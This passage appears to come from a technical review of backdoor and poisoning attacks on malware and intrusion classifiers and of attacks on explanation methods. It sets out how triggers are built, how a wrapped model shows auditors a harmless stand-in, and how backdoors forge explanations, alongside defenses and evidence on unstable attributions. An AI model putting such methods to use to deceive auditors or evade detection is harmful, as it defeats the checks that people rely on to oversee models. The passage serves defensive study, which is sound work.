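So far, the attacker had edited feature vectors. To make the trigger realistic, Yang and colleagues collected pieces of working code from benign apps and recorded which features each piece would add. They found code for 2,171 of the 10,000 features. Each piece could also add unwanted features, so they chose the pieces that added the fewest and included these extra features in the final trigger.

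| Protected family | Features in the trigger | Success on that family | Success on other malware | MNTD's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 31 | 92.5% | 13.3% | 0.524 |
| Leadbolt | 6 | 79.1% | 4.1% | 0.514 to 0.533 |
| Tencentprotect | 53 | 92.0% | 41.8% | 0.521 to 0.566 |

Requiring real code hardly weakened the attack on two of the three families. It didn't help MNTD either, which had an AUC of at most 0.556 even when the defender knew exactly which 2,171 features the attacker could use.

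A defender could adapt by searching for a separate trigger in each malware family. Yang and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it, and they note that the attacker could respond by dividing the family into smaller groups with different triggers. The search would also have little data for most families. Their dataset had 400 families averaging 37 samples each, and the 13 largest accounted for 80% of the malware. Another suggestion is to remove features that distinguish one family from the rest, since the attack was less selective for families that resembled other malware. That would make a selective backdoor harder to plant, but it could also reduce accuracy somewhat.

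### Comparing an intrusion detector with a trusted copy

If every model has small patterns that make it classify malicious inputs as benign, a defender needs to know which ones a clean model would have. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, propose training a clean model for comparison. They used a neural network with five hidden layers and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a public dataset with more than 80 features per network flow.

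Spelter and colleagues search one feature at a time for the smallest change that makes a chosen share of attack flows, such as 80%, look benign. They try adding a fixed amount to the feature's value, replacing it with a fixed number, and replacing it with values taken from benign flows. They chose this search, which is much simpler than Neural Cleanse's, because network features differ so much in scale and meaning that optimizing them together was unstable.

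The search did poorly by itself. When they poisoned the number of reply packets per second, that feature ranked only 21st by the size of the change needed, because twenty harmless features were easier to exploit. The toy scorer had the same problem with benign strings.

The defender therefore trains a second model with the same design on a small set of trusted data and runs the same search on it. For feature $i$, let $a_i$ be the difference between the two models in the smallest change needed, and $b_i$ the difference in the best success rate. After dividing each by its largest value over all features, the suspicion score is

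$$\text{score}_i = \frac{a_i + b_i + \sqrt{a_i^2 + b_i^2}}{3}.$$

When the poisoned feature was the flow's duration, it had the largest difference in the first measure, so $a$ was 1. Its difference in success rate was 0.1625 and the largest for any feature was 0.185, so $b$ was 0.88. This gives a score of 1.07, above the next feature's 0.67. When the poisoned feature was the reply packet rate, which had ranked 21st, it also came first, with a score of 0.99. In the remaining case, the poisoned feature was the total time between reply packets, which scored 0.889 and came second to the reply packet rate, at 0.914. A defender who checked the top two features would have found the poisoned one in every case.

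These results are encouraging, but they only show how well the method locates a backdoor when there is one. The formula doesn't show whether one exists. Since the largest $b$ is always 1, some feature will score at least 0.67 even if the two models differ only slightly. They would differ somewhat even without a backdoor, because one of them trained on much less data. Spelter and colleagues don't report scores for a clean model, so there is no basis for setting an alarm threshold or estimating a false positive rate.

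The study also shows that a network backdoor may need very little poisoned data. Spelter and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.0005% to 1%. They describe 0.001%, which would be 100 flows in a training set of ten million, as enough for a highly effective backdoor, and timing features did reach high success rates at very low poisoning levels. But in the detailed results for password-guessing attacks, the success rate was 28% at 0.001%, 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed about the same, so it did not reveal the backdoor.

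After finding the trigger's feature, the defender can remove suspicious training samples and retrain, or repair the model by switching off the neurons that react most strongly to the trigger and then training briefly on clean data. The repair cut the attack's success rate to between 1% and 3% at four of five poisoning levels. At the fifth level, 0.005%, the attack still succeeded 26% of the time, and the paper doesn't explain why.

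Spelter and colleagues also planted triggers that used two features together, which made the attack more effective at low poisoning rates. They report no detection results for these triggers. A search that changes one feature at a time could miss a backdoor that needs both, so an attacker who knew about the method would have good reason to use a two-feature trigger.

Dependencies between features are a problem here too. A flow's packet rate is its number of packets divided by its duration, so changing a real flow's duration must also change at least one of the other two values. The search changes the duration alone, so it may rank a feature highly because of flows that can't exist. A real trigger made by delaying packets would change several timing features at once.

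### Repairing a model without finding the trigger

A defender who can't reliably recover the trigger can still try to remove the backdoor. The simplest method is ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training on a small clean dataset. It usually fails because clean files rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it.

Nguyen and colleagues' method, PBP ("post-training backdoor purification"), tries to find and reverse the parts of the network that support the backdoor. It relies on batch normalization, a common component that keeps running averages of the values passing through each layer during training. If some training samples were poisoned, those averages partly reflect them.

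1. Start a new network with random weights and train it on the clean dataset. Besides learning to detect malware, it has to match the layer averages of the suspicious model.
2. Mark the weights with the largest gradients during this training. They matter most for imitating the suspicious model, so they are the best candidates for carrying the backdoor.
3. Discard the new network, and add a little random noise to all the weights of the original model.
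4. Fine-tune the original on the clean data. In every other round, push the marked weights in the opposite direction from normal training.

Pushing the marked weights the wrong way in every round would damage ordinary detection too much, so rounds of normal training in between undo some of the damage.

The researchers tested PBP against the explanation-guided attack on EMBER data and against Jigsaw Puzzle on Android apps, using clean data equal to 10% of the training set.

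| Data and share poisoned | Attack success, before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After PBP | Accuracy, before and after PBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER, 0.5% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 17.8% | 99.0%, 96.6% |
| EMBER, 1% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 15.4% | 98.9%, 96.5% |
| EMBER, 5% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 17.6% | 99.0%, 96.4% |
| Android, 0.5% | 82.9% | 81.5% | 3.8% | 98.5%, 96.8% |
| Android, 1% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 98.6%, 96.9% |
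| Android, 5% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.9% | 98.6%, 96.9% |

PBP reduced attack success to almost zero in some of the Android tests, but on EMBER about one triggered file in six still got through. The drop from 100% to almost zero reported in the paper's summary therefore doesn't apply to all the results. None of the five other fine-tuning methods tested made any real difference on EMBER. Jigsaw Puzzle was the easier backdoor to remove, even though it had evaded MNTD so well. Two of the other methods sometimes removed it almost completely at higher poisoning rates, but they failed when only 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

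The loss of accuracy is more serious than it looks because, as Nguyen and colleagues explain, the repaired model labels more benign files malicious. Half of EMBER's test files are benign, so if all the additional errors are false positives, a 2.4-point fall in accuracy means a rise of nearly 5 points in the false positive rate. That would be almost 50,000 more false alarms per million benign files, far too many for a malware scanner. On the Android data, another 20 rounds of ordinary training recovered between 0.7 and 1.4 points of accuracy, and attack success stayed between 0.03% and 8%. The paper gives no such figures for EMBER.

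The extra false alarms also make the EMBER result harder to interpret. A clean model misses up to 90% of the malware that carries this trigger, but the repaired model misses only 15% to 18%. PBP therefore did more than undo the poisoning, and some of the additional detection may come from labeling more files malicious in general. Comparing the repaired model with a clean one at the same false positive rate would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the backdoor.

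PBP worked on Android with 983 clean samples, 1% of the training set, and the defender can run it without first deciding whether the model has a backdoor. But it needs a neural network, so it doesn't apply to decision-tree models like EMBER's baseline. It also assumes that the fine-tuning data is clean, and Nguyen and colleagues leave the effect of poisoned data to future work. A company that collects its fine-tuning samples from the same public sources as the model's supplier might also collect the attacker's files.

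## Models trained to give innocent-looking explanations

The toy scorer's backdoor left one reliable trace, an attribution of about −5 for the odd section name on any file that contained it. A supplier who controls the model can try to remove this trace by making the attributions misleading as well as the verdict. Clustering attributions, pasting suspicious regions onto other inputs and training a detector on clean explanations can all fail if the attributions don't reflect what the model does.

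People may also fail to notice manipulated explanations. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes an experiment in which such explanations deceived many of the 140 crowdworkers who were judging whether a model had classified film reviews correctly.

### What access the attacker needs

Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, a doctoral thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, sorts attacks on explanations by what the attacker controls. Besides single inputs, there are three possibilities:

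| What the attacker controls | Who is exposed |
|---|---|
| The whole service, including the explanations | Customers and auditors who can only send queries |
| The model's weights | Buyers of trained models, companies that outsource training, and companies whose model an intruder replaces |
| Only the training data | Companies that train on files from public sources |

Deceiving customers is easiest for an attacker who runs the whole service, because the service can explain a harmless stand-in model instead of the one that gives the verdicts. According to Baniecki and Biecek's survey, Merrer and Trédan found in experiments that a customer would need an impractically large number of queries to detect the substitution.

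An attacker who can change only the training data has much less control. Noppel describes an attempt, in a master's thesis, to plant an explanation-controlling backdoor this way. It worked in some settings, but the attacker had to alter every training batch individually, and a different graphics card or batch order was enough to stop it. This version of the attack therefore poses little threat to a security company that trains its own models.

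An attacker can also plant a backdoor during training and disguise the explanations later. In another of Noppel's experiments, the attacker used mislabeled copies of 1% of the training images to plant an ordinary backdoor, then adjusted the pixels outside the trigger in each triggered image until its explanation looked right. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked every time, and the Grad-CAM explanations closely matched those of a clean model. But the second step used a copy of the trained model and fine control over the input, which malware authors rarely have.

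### Models that recognize an explainer's queries

SHAP, leave-one-out and LIME all run the model on altered copies of an input. LIME, a popular method, fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on these copies and uses that model's weights as scores. Many of the copies are unnatural. For a Windows program, an explainer might combine one file's size with another's byte counts, a combination no real file would have.

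Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a model can exploit this. Their attacker wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier $f$ and has to let regulators query it. The attacker wraps $f$ together with a harmless classifier $\psi$ and a third model that judges whether an input looks real:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

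Real people get decisions from the discriminatory model $f$, while the explainer mostly measures the innocent-looking model $\psi$. The researchers tested this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, using only race or gender in $f$ each time. They did not test it on security data.

When $\psi$ used one harmless feature, that feature replaced the sensitive one at the top of LIME's ranking for every test case in two datasets and for 91% in the third. The wrapped model still gave the same decision as $f$ on every real test case. The attack was less effective against SHAP. The sensitive feature dropped from the top of the ranking in 84% to 100% of cases, but only in 67% and 71% when $\psi$ used two harmless features. The wrapped model also gave the same decision as $f$ on only 75% to 91% of real cases, so the attacker lost some control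 over the decisions by hiding the sensitive feature from SHAP.

Slack and colleagues attribute the weaker result with two features to completeness, which forces SHAP to put the whole change in output somewhere. The toy scorer shows where it can go. Suppose the scorer applies its −5 only to real files and drops it for every altered copy. The unpadded malware with the odd section name still scores −3.0, but its SHAP values change:

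| SHAP values | Packed | Injection call | Signature | Benign strings | Section name | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 1.6 | 1.35 | 0.4 | 0 | −5.0 | −1.65 |
| Backdoor that ignores altered copies | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.65 |

The −5 now appears only when all five features have their real values, so SHAP divides it equally among them. Completeness holds in both rows, but the section name no longer stands out. With EMBER's 2,351 features, each share would be about −0.002.

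The deception depends on how well the third model tells real inputs from altered ones. On the defendants' records, LIME was very vulnerable once that model's F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP began to be fooled at about 0.45, but only a very accurate model hid the bias from it completely. The defender's settings also affect the attack, which was stronger when SHAP's reference was all zeros, a natural choice for features that are either present or absent.

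A buyer with the model file could notice that it contains three models, so this version mainly threatens customers who can only send queries. However, Noppel reports that later attacks have misled LIME and SHAP using only poisoned training data.

### Testing for a switch

Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for inconsistency between the model's outputs on real inputs and its outputs on an explainer's queries. Their auditor sees only the model's final labels and has real samples that the attacker probably didn't train on.

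1. Run the model on the real samples and store its labels.
2. For each new input, find the nearest stored samples. Let $d_{\text{same}}$ be the typical distance to those with the label that the model gave the new input, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to those with the other label.
3. Score how normal the label is:

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}}.$$

4. Compare the scores for held-out real inputs with those for the explainer's altered copies, and flag the model if the copies score much lower.

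If the model labels a query malicious, but the query's malicious neighbors are at distance 3 and its benign neighbors are at distance 1, the score is 0.25. The label is suspicious because the query looks more like the benign samples.

The last step compares the areas under the two cumulative distributions, which for scores between 0 and 1 is the same as measuring how far the average score falls. With SHAP, the fall was at most 0.00 for the three honest models and at least 0.12 for the five deceptive ones, which leaves a wide gap. With LIME, the largest fall for an honest model was 0.11 and the smallest for a deceptive one was 0.12. A threshold between these two values separates the models perfectly, but an auditor would be unlikely to pick it in advance.

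The auditor can use the same score to repair an explanation, by discarding queries with abnormal labels and drawing new ones until there are enough. On the defendants' records, the rank correlation between LIME's feature scores and the features the model actually used was 0.31 for the honest model. It fell to 0.10 under the two-feature attack and returned to 0.31 after the repair.

These results are for Slack and colleagues' original attack, which was not designed to pass the test. An attacker who knew about the test could make the harmless classifier agree with $f$ more often, but it would then hide less of $f$'s behavior.

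The test would also struggle with a malware backdoor. Around a clean file, the toy scorer gives the same answers with or without the switch, so the auditor would need a file that contains the trigger to find an inconsistency. Distances are also less informative when there are thousands of features, many irrelevant to the verdict.

Other defenses are designed to make the explainer's queries more realistic, so that the model can't recognize them. Carmichael and Scheirer note that one such version of LIME withstands the original attack but needs discrete data and constraints written by experts. Drebin's features are discrete, and an expert could rule out some impossible combinations, but writing rules for hundreds of thousands of strings would take a lot of work. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent defense against the same attack.

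### Backdoors that control the explanation

Gradient-based methods don't need altered copies of the input, but a supplier can distort their explanations by changing the model's weights. In *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) trained networks in which a trigger controls the explanation, the verdict or both. The network's design stays the same, and inputs without the trigger get nearly normal verdicts and explanations, so a buyer who checks accuracy and looks at a few explanations would see little wrong.

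The attacker can use the trigger in three ways:

- The verdict stays correct, but the explanation changes.
- The verdict changes, and the explanation points to something irrelevant.
- The verdict changes, but the explanation stays as it would be without the trigger.

Noppel's thesis reports fuller results for CIFAR-10, where the researchers attacked explanations from the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM, which weights a Grad-CAM-style heatmap by relevance propagation. Triggers designed to change the model's prediction did so at least 99% of the time. Accuracy on clean images stayed between about 91% and 92%, compared with 91.9% before the attack. A single model could respond to four triggers, each with its own false explanation.

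A backdoor disguised by keeping the original explanation defeated two defenses that use Grad-CAM to find the trigger. The first, SentiNet, cut out a region that overlapped the trigger by 62% to 74% for an ordinary backdoor, depending on the threshold, but by at most 1% for the disguised one. A classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements separated triggered from clean images with at least 99% accuracy for the ordinary backdoor and 56% to 65% for the disguised one, where guessing would give 50%.

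The other defense, Februus, cuts out the highlighted region and fills the gap with generated content. It reduced the ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.3%. The disguised backdoor still succeeded at least 99.9% of the time because Februus replaced the wrong part of the image.

### The same attack on Android malware

Noppel and colleagues point out that keeping the original explanation makes little sense for malware, because a benign verdict would then come with a list of malicious features. They therefore had the trigger change the verdict to benign and replace the explanation with ten features common in harmless apps.

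They used 129,728 apps in Drebin's format, including 12,735 malicious ones. The classifier was a neural network with two hidden layers, trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The trigger consisted of ten network addresses, which an author can add to an app without changing how it runs. Noppel gives averages over ten runs:

| | Original model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
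| F1 score without the trigger | 68% | 67% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 66% | 57% |
| Malware caught without the trigger | 70% | 81% |
| Malware caught with the trigger | 70% | 0% |

On triggered malware, 99.9% of the top ten features matched the attacker's list. In one app, the original top feature was permission to draw windows over other apps. With the trigger, the top feature was permission to check the network connection, and other top features included internet access and the app's normal starting point, so an analyst who trusted the explanation would think the app was ordinary.

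The backdoor left some traces. On apps without the trigger, only 88% of the new model's top ten features matched the original's, and more of its alarms were false. It also caught more malware, and this combination suggests that it favors malicious verdicts, although Noppel writes that it favors benign ones. A buyer without a clean version of the model can't make these comparisons, and the alarm figures varied by several percentage points between runs.

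The false explanation was also almost the same for every triggered app. A defender who compared explanations across many apps might notice the repetition, but Noppel didn't test this.

For Drebin, the researchers attacked only plain gradient explanations, which can give a high score to a feature the app doesn't contain. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives every absent feature a score of zero, so an attacker could highlight only features the app contains. This limits the possible false explanations but doesn't rule them out, since most apps contain some harmless features.

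### Comparing explanation methods

When Noppel's backdoor targeted the plain gradient on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM didn't produce the false explanation. Backdoors aimed at either of these two closely related methods partly transferred to the other, but not to the plain gradient. A defender who ran all three methods and looked for disagreement would have had a good chance of noticing these attacks.

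An informed attacker can target all three at once. The table shows the mean squared error between the explanation that each method gave and the false one that the attacker wanted, so a low number means a successful forgery:

| Method the defender uses | Attack on this method alone | Attack on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.120 | 0.050 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.043 | 0.030 |
| Relevance-CAM | 0.057 | 0.030 |

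Vardhan and colleagues failed to fool five explanation methods at once by altering inputs, so controlling the model's weights seems to make the task much easier. The attacker still has to guess which methods the defender will use, and Noppel thinks covering every possibility is probably impractical. A defender could benefit from keeping the choice secret or picking at random among methods, preferably from different families.

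Noppel also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input, and found that it slightly weakened the original attack. But when the attacker trained the backdoor against SmoothGrad, the trigger changed every prediction and again produced the false explanation. Adding noise directly to the inputs damaged accuracy on clean images long before it stopped the trigger.

*Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) presents a defense that targets the backdoor itself. According to Noppel, it replaces the network's batch normalization layers with layers that normalize each channel separately. Noppel considers it an open question whether this works against an attacker who expects the change. It is also unclear whether methods that remove ordinary backdoors work on backdoors that control explanations. The explanation-controlling backdoors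 changed the weights more than ordinary ones did, which might help detect them, but measuring the change requires the original weights.

### Training explanations to resist attack

Noppel's explanation-aware version of adversarial training also attacks the explanations during training and teaches the model to keep them stable. This takes a lot of extra computation, both to attack the explanations and to include them in the training objective. Surprisingly, ordinary adversarial training was enough to make Grad-CAM explanations robust.

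This defense is meant to counter an informed attacker who alters inputs. It can't protect a buyer from a dishonest supplier, who controls the training and can omit the defense or plant a backdoor afterwards.

Stable explanations can also make attacks harder to detect. If an explanation must stay the same whenever an input changes slightly, an attacker can more easily change the verdict while keeping the original explanation. Noppel therefore argues that a defender might require the explanation to change greatly whenever the verdict changes. But that would help an attacker who wants to change both and doesn't care what the new explanation looks like. The defender has to decide which attack matters more, and a detector that looks for odd attributions can only catch attacks that change them.

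### Explaining with a separately trained model

A supplier can't directly control the explanations of a model that the defender trained. Carmichael and Scheirer describe tests by Schneider and colleagues, who used 35 separately trained image networks to check whether another network's Grad-CAM explanations were genuine. One version of the check learned from explanations labeled genuine or manipulated. The other used no such labels and tested whether the explanations helped reproduce the verdicts as well as the separate networks' explanations did. Schneider and colleagues concluded that detection is difficult without knowledge of the subject.

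Another option is to train a surrogate, a second model that imitates the supplied one, and explain the surrogate instead. Noppel mentions a version that uses adversarial training to make the surrogate more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. This training prepares the surrogate for changes in the data, which is a different problem from a backdoor planted by the supplier.

For malware, a surrogate trained only on trusted files should not learn the backdoor, because those files don't contain the trigger. It would probably still classify the triggered malware as malicious, and its attributions would show the evidence that the supplied model's explanation had hidden. But the defender could raise an alarm just because the two models disagreed, without using any explanation. An imperfect surrogate would also disagree with the supplied model on some ordinary files, and each of those disagreements would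 be a false alarm.

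## Unstable attributions and false alarms on security data

Attributions can look odd even without an attack, because the explainer may use different reference data, two features may carry the same information, or the explanation method may rely on random sampling. This adds false alarms or forces the defender to set a looser threshold and miss more attacks.

### Changing the reference data

SHAP compares each file with a background, the collection of files that supplies the average values. Suppose the toy scorer's owner replaces the original background with programs from a large company's computers. Commercial software is often packed, usually signed and full of text. The averages rise from 0.2 to 0.6 for packing, from 0.1 to 0.3 for the injection call, from 0.4 to 0.8 for the signature and from 100 to 500 for benign strings. The scorer itself stays the same, so the padded malware and the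 bare harmless program both still score −1.0. Their SHAP values do not stay the same:

| File and background | Packed | Injection call | Signature | Benign strings | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded malware, original | 1.6 | 1.35 | 0.4 | −3.0 | 6.35 |
| Padded malware, company | 0.8 | 1.05 | 0.8 | −1.0 | 3.65 |
| Harmless program, original | −0.4 | −0.15 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
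| Harmless program, company | −1.2 | −0.45 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.95 |

With the first background, a detector that flags sums above 4 catches the malware. With the second, it misses the malware and flags the harmless program, mainly because a program without text is unusual compared with that background.

Either background is a valid choice. A defender can make the scores repeatable by keeping one background fixed, but a threshold that works with one company's background may fail with another's.

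### Features that carry the same information

SHAP also needs a rule for filling in the features it treats as unknown. Interventional SHAP draws them from the background data regardless of the known features, while conditional SHAP draws them only from files that match those features.

Packed files tend to have high entropy, meaning that their bytes look random. Suppose that in the toy data a file has high entropy exactly when it is packed, and that the scorer does not use entropy. For a packed file, interventional SHAP correctly assigns 1.6 to packing and zero to entropy. However, it does so by scoring packed files with low entropy, which do not occur in the data. This is harmless for a linear model, but a more complex model may behave arbitrarily on inputs unlike its training data. Conditional SHAP avoids such inputs but assigns 0.8 each to packing and entropy, crediting a feature that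 the scorer never uses.

*Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* proves the general result. If $m$ features all reveal the same information and the model uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives each $1/m$ of the credit. An unused feature's score can even change sign. Let the model's output $g(B)$ depend only on feature $B$, and let $R$ be an unused feature that is correlated with $B$. Then

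$$\phi_R = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B)\mid R=r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr).$$

Suppose a model adds 2 points for packing and uses nothing else, and 20% of all files are packed. If 40% of large files are packed, a large file gets +0.2 for its size. If only 10% of large files are packed, it gets −0.1.

In the paper's experiment with exact copies of 20 EMBER 2018 features, the originals lost 49.5% of their credit with LightGBM, close to the 50% predicted by the $1/m$ rule. With up to 100 copies added, the average loss was 45% with LightGBM and 38% with XGBoost, another decision-tree method. The XGBoost results were erratic, with some groups of features losing more than 80% of their credit and others gaining credit. Adding copies didn't change accuracy.

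The paper describes the models as fixed, but it explains the XGBoost results by how the software chooses between identical features when building trees. The models must therefore have been trained on data that included the copies. The experiment is a weak test of the theorem for this reason, but it is good evidence that retraining can rearrange attributions without changing accuracy.

Attributions averaged over many inputs are more stable than those for single inputs. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares SHAP rankings across five splits of three traffic datasets. The average rank correlation between splits was 0.84 to 0.94 over all features, but only 0.57 to 0.66 within a small group of related entropy features, because features that share inputs swapped places in the ranking. A detector that checks files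 or flows one at a time can't average out such swaps.

Feature hashing makes attribution scores ambiguous because different features can share a bin, though it doesn't make the scores vary between runs. If a program imports 100 functions and EMBER's format assigns them at random to 1,024 bins, about five pairs of functions will share a bin. When a harmless update adds a function that shares a bin with a suspicious one, the attribution can look the same as if the update had added the suspicious function.

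### Random sampling and disagreement between methods

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues made the main early comparison in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019). They rebuilt four neural-network systems: two for Android malware, one for malicious PDF files and one for vulnerabilities in source code. They ran each of six explanation methods three times on the same inputs and measured how many of the top ten features two runs shared. For Android bytecode, where one app can have half a million features, they used the top 50. LEMNA, one of the six methods, is a relative of LIME designed for security.

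| Method | Android, Drebin features | PDF files | Android bytecode | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 48% | 45% | 4% | 45% |
| LEMNA | 42% | 30% | 2% | 42% |
| SHAP, by sampling | 26% | 41% | 1% | 44% |
| Gradient, IG, relevance propagation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first three methods estimate scores from randomly altered copies of the input, so a different random draw gives a different list. Using more copies would reduce the variation but take longer.

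Sampling can also produce an empty explanation. The method needs some altered copies to get the opposite verdict, and deleting features from a benign app rarely makes it look malicious. For the Drebin-style system, a usable explanation required roughly 5% of an app's copies to change verdict, and only 31% of benign apps reached 5%. This gap is serious because disguised malware is by definition among the files labeled benign.

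SHAP can sometimes run without sampling. In *Extending XReason* (2025), two SHAP runs on CIC-IDS2017 traffic gave identical scores and rankings, while LIME's changed every time. But a repeatable explanation can still be misleading. The same study compared both methods with formal explanations, which use logic to find features that provably account for a verdict. The average rank correlation was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME. These correlations somewhat overstate the disagreement, because a formal explanation only divides features into two groups and can't match a full ranking. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) found SHAP less stable than a logic-based method across flows of the same attack type, and reports that SHAP missed some features that matter for security.

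Recent comparisons disagree on the best method. Warnecke and colleagues recommended integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Kalakoti and colleagues preferred DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. They explained 2,000 alerts from the Tallinn security team and correlated the attributions with how much the output changed when they replaced the features. The correlation was 0.76 for DeepLIFT and 0.18 for integrated gradients.

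Arreche and Abdallah (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, changed the two features that each explanation method ranked highest for a flow and checked whether the classifier's verdict changed. On port scans from CIC-IDS2017, the verdict changed for 98% of flows with DeepLIFT, 31% with integrated gradients and none with relevance propagation. On denial-of-service traffic, the order was reversed, with 43% for DeepLIFT, 83% for integrated gradients and 97% for relevance propagation. Arreche and Abdallah advise against using any of the three methods in production yet.

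Two similar models can also have different explanations. Warnecke and colleagues trained copies of their malware classifiers on the originals' outputs. When explained with the same method, a copy and its original shared about 70% of their top ten features on Android apps and 55% on PDF files. A defender who compares a purchased model's attributions with those of a trusted copy should expect differences of this size even if the supplier is honest.

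### Explanations based on impossible traffic

Traffic features follow rules. For example, a flow's largest packet can't be smaller than its average packet, and TCP flags must be zero in a flow that uses another protocol. Explainers often break these rules when they alter an input. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) prove that an explainer that queries impossible flows can give different explanations for two models that behave identically on every flow that obeys the rules, and therefore on all real traffic. An explainer that queries only flows that obey the rules must give both models the same explanation.

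They built versions of LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT that account for the rules, and tested them on four traffic datasets with three types of classifier. In six of the twelve LIME comparisons, standard LIME returned the same top features on every run, while the new version's average overlap was only 0.575. So LIME's perfect repeatability depended on how it altered the flows. The new version changed both the sampling and the treatment of rule violations, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

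The audit also measured the correlation between LIME's attributions and the change in output when the researchers replaced the top features. This correlation changed sign in five of the twelve comparisons, including all four with a neural network, where its average fell from 0.28 to −0.07. Someone choosing an explainer by this measure could reach opposite conclusions depending on how LIME altered the flows.

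Agreement between configurations was low, with average rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.31 on the four datasets. Some of those comparisons involved different classifiers, whose explanations could legitimately differ. But even for a single neural network on one dataset, the correlation between LIME and SHAP was −0.14. The new versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which used the same rule to choose reference inputs, correlated above 0.91 on three datasets. Much of the disagreement between methods may therefore come from the choice of reference inputs.

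In one test directly relevant to detection, the researchers perturbed some features of a flow and checked whether LIME ranked them highly. Standard LIME ranked a perturbed feature first 6% of the time, and the new version did so 15% of the time. Even with this improvement, an analyst who followed LIME's top feature would usually be examining a feature that had not been perturbed.

### Ordinary noise

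Some detectors, such as PASA, assume that attributions of untouched inputs react predictably to small changes. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) tested this assumption on CIC-IoT2023, the dataset Sharma and colleagues used for their fingerprint detector. Tolay added tiny amounts of noise to nine numerical features of 100 flows, and counted only changes that left the model's verdict the same and moved its confidence by at most five percentage points.

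With XGBoost, at least one of the top five features changed in half or more of the tests. The top five usually stayed the same for a single decision tree and a random forest. For all three models, the attributions changed more on attack traffic than on benign traffic, about six times as much for the decision tree. A detector that flags large changes in attributions might therefore mistake ordinary attacks for manipulated inputs.

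### Clean models that look backdoored

A model learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, including accidents of data collection. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained malware classifiers on sets of 8,792 Windows files. Half of each set was packed malware, and the share of packed files in the benign half varied. They then used TRUSTEE, which fits a small decision tree to imitate a model, to find the most important features.

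When none of the benign files were packed, the top feature in four of five runs was the text "QQSV", which occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files but in fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. A common compiler produces this byte pattern when a function saves values at its start. Packing scrambles it, so its presence mostly shows that a file isn't packed. When packed benign files were added, the classifier switched to byte patterns from digital certificates. The researchers judged that 85% to 90% of the important features had little to do with malicious behavior.

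Some of these features are reasonable evidence, since legitimate companies sign their software. But "QQSV" looks just like a trigger because it is short, is unrelated to what the program does, and pushes many files toward "benign". An accurate explanation would give it a large negative score, and a search for small triggers could well find it. A defender might conclude that the supplier had planted a backdoor, when the supplier had only chosen its training files badly.

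On EMBER data, one feature had nearly all the importance in two of three runs, and the top feature was different in each run. Taken literally, this would make a clean model look extremely suspicious. But the result may reflect TRUSTEE's small tree more than the classifier. A tree with a single feature is unlikely to imitate an accurate malware classifier well, and the paper doesn't report how well TRUSTEE's tree did.

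CIC-IoT2023 has a similar oddity in a feature called "Number", whose median is 10 in benign traffic and 100 in attacks. Such round values suggest that the dataset's makers grouped packets differently for different kinds of traffic, although Tolay's tests don't settle this. XGBoost relied heavily on the feature, yet retraining without it changed the F1 score only from 0.98560 to 0.98557, because other features carried the same information. Unchanged accuracy after removing a suspicious feature therefore doesn't show that the feature was harmless or that the model no longer depends on the flaw.

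Tolay also found that 55% of the rows in the dataset were exact duplicates. If a researcher splits such data at random, many test flows will also be in the training set. A detector trained on clean explanations will then be tested on some of the clean flows it was trained on, and its false positive rate will look too low. Sharma and colleagues' rate of 0.45% could be too low for this reason if they didn't remove the duplicates first.

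### From detection rates to alerts

Manipulation detectors face the same false-alarm problem as ordinary malware scanners. If 100 of a million files a day are manipulated, a detector that catches 90% of them at a false positive rate of 1% raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the inputs is manipulated, and $T$ and $F$ are the true and false positive rates, the share of alerts that are real is

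$$\frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}.$$

| False positive rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
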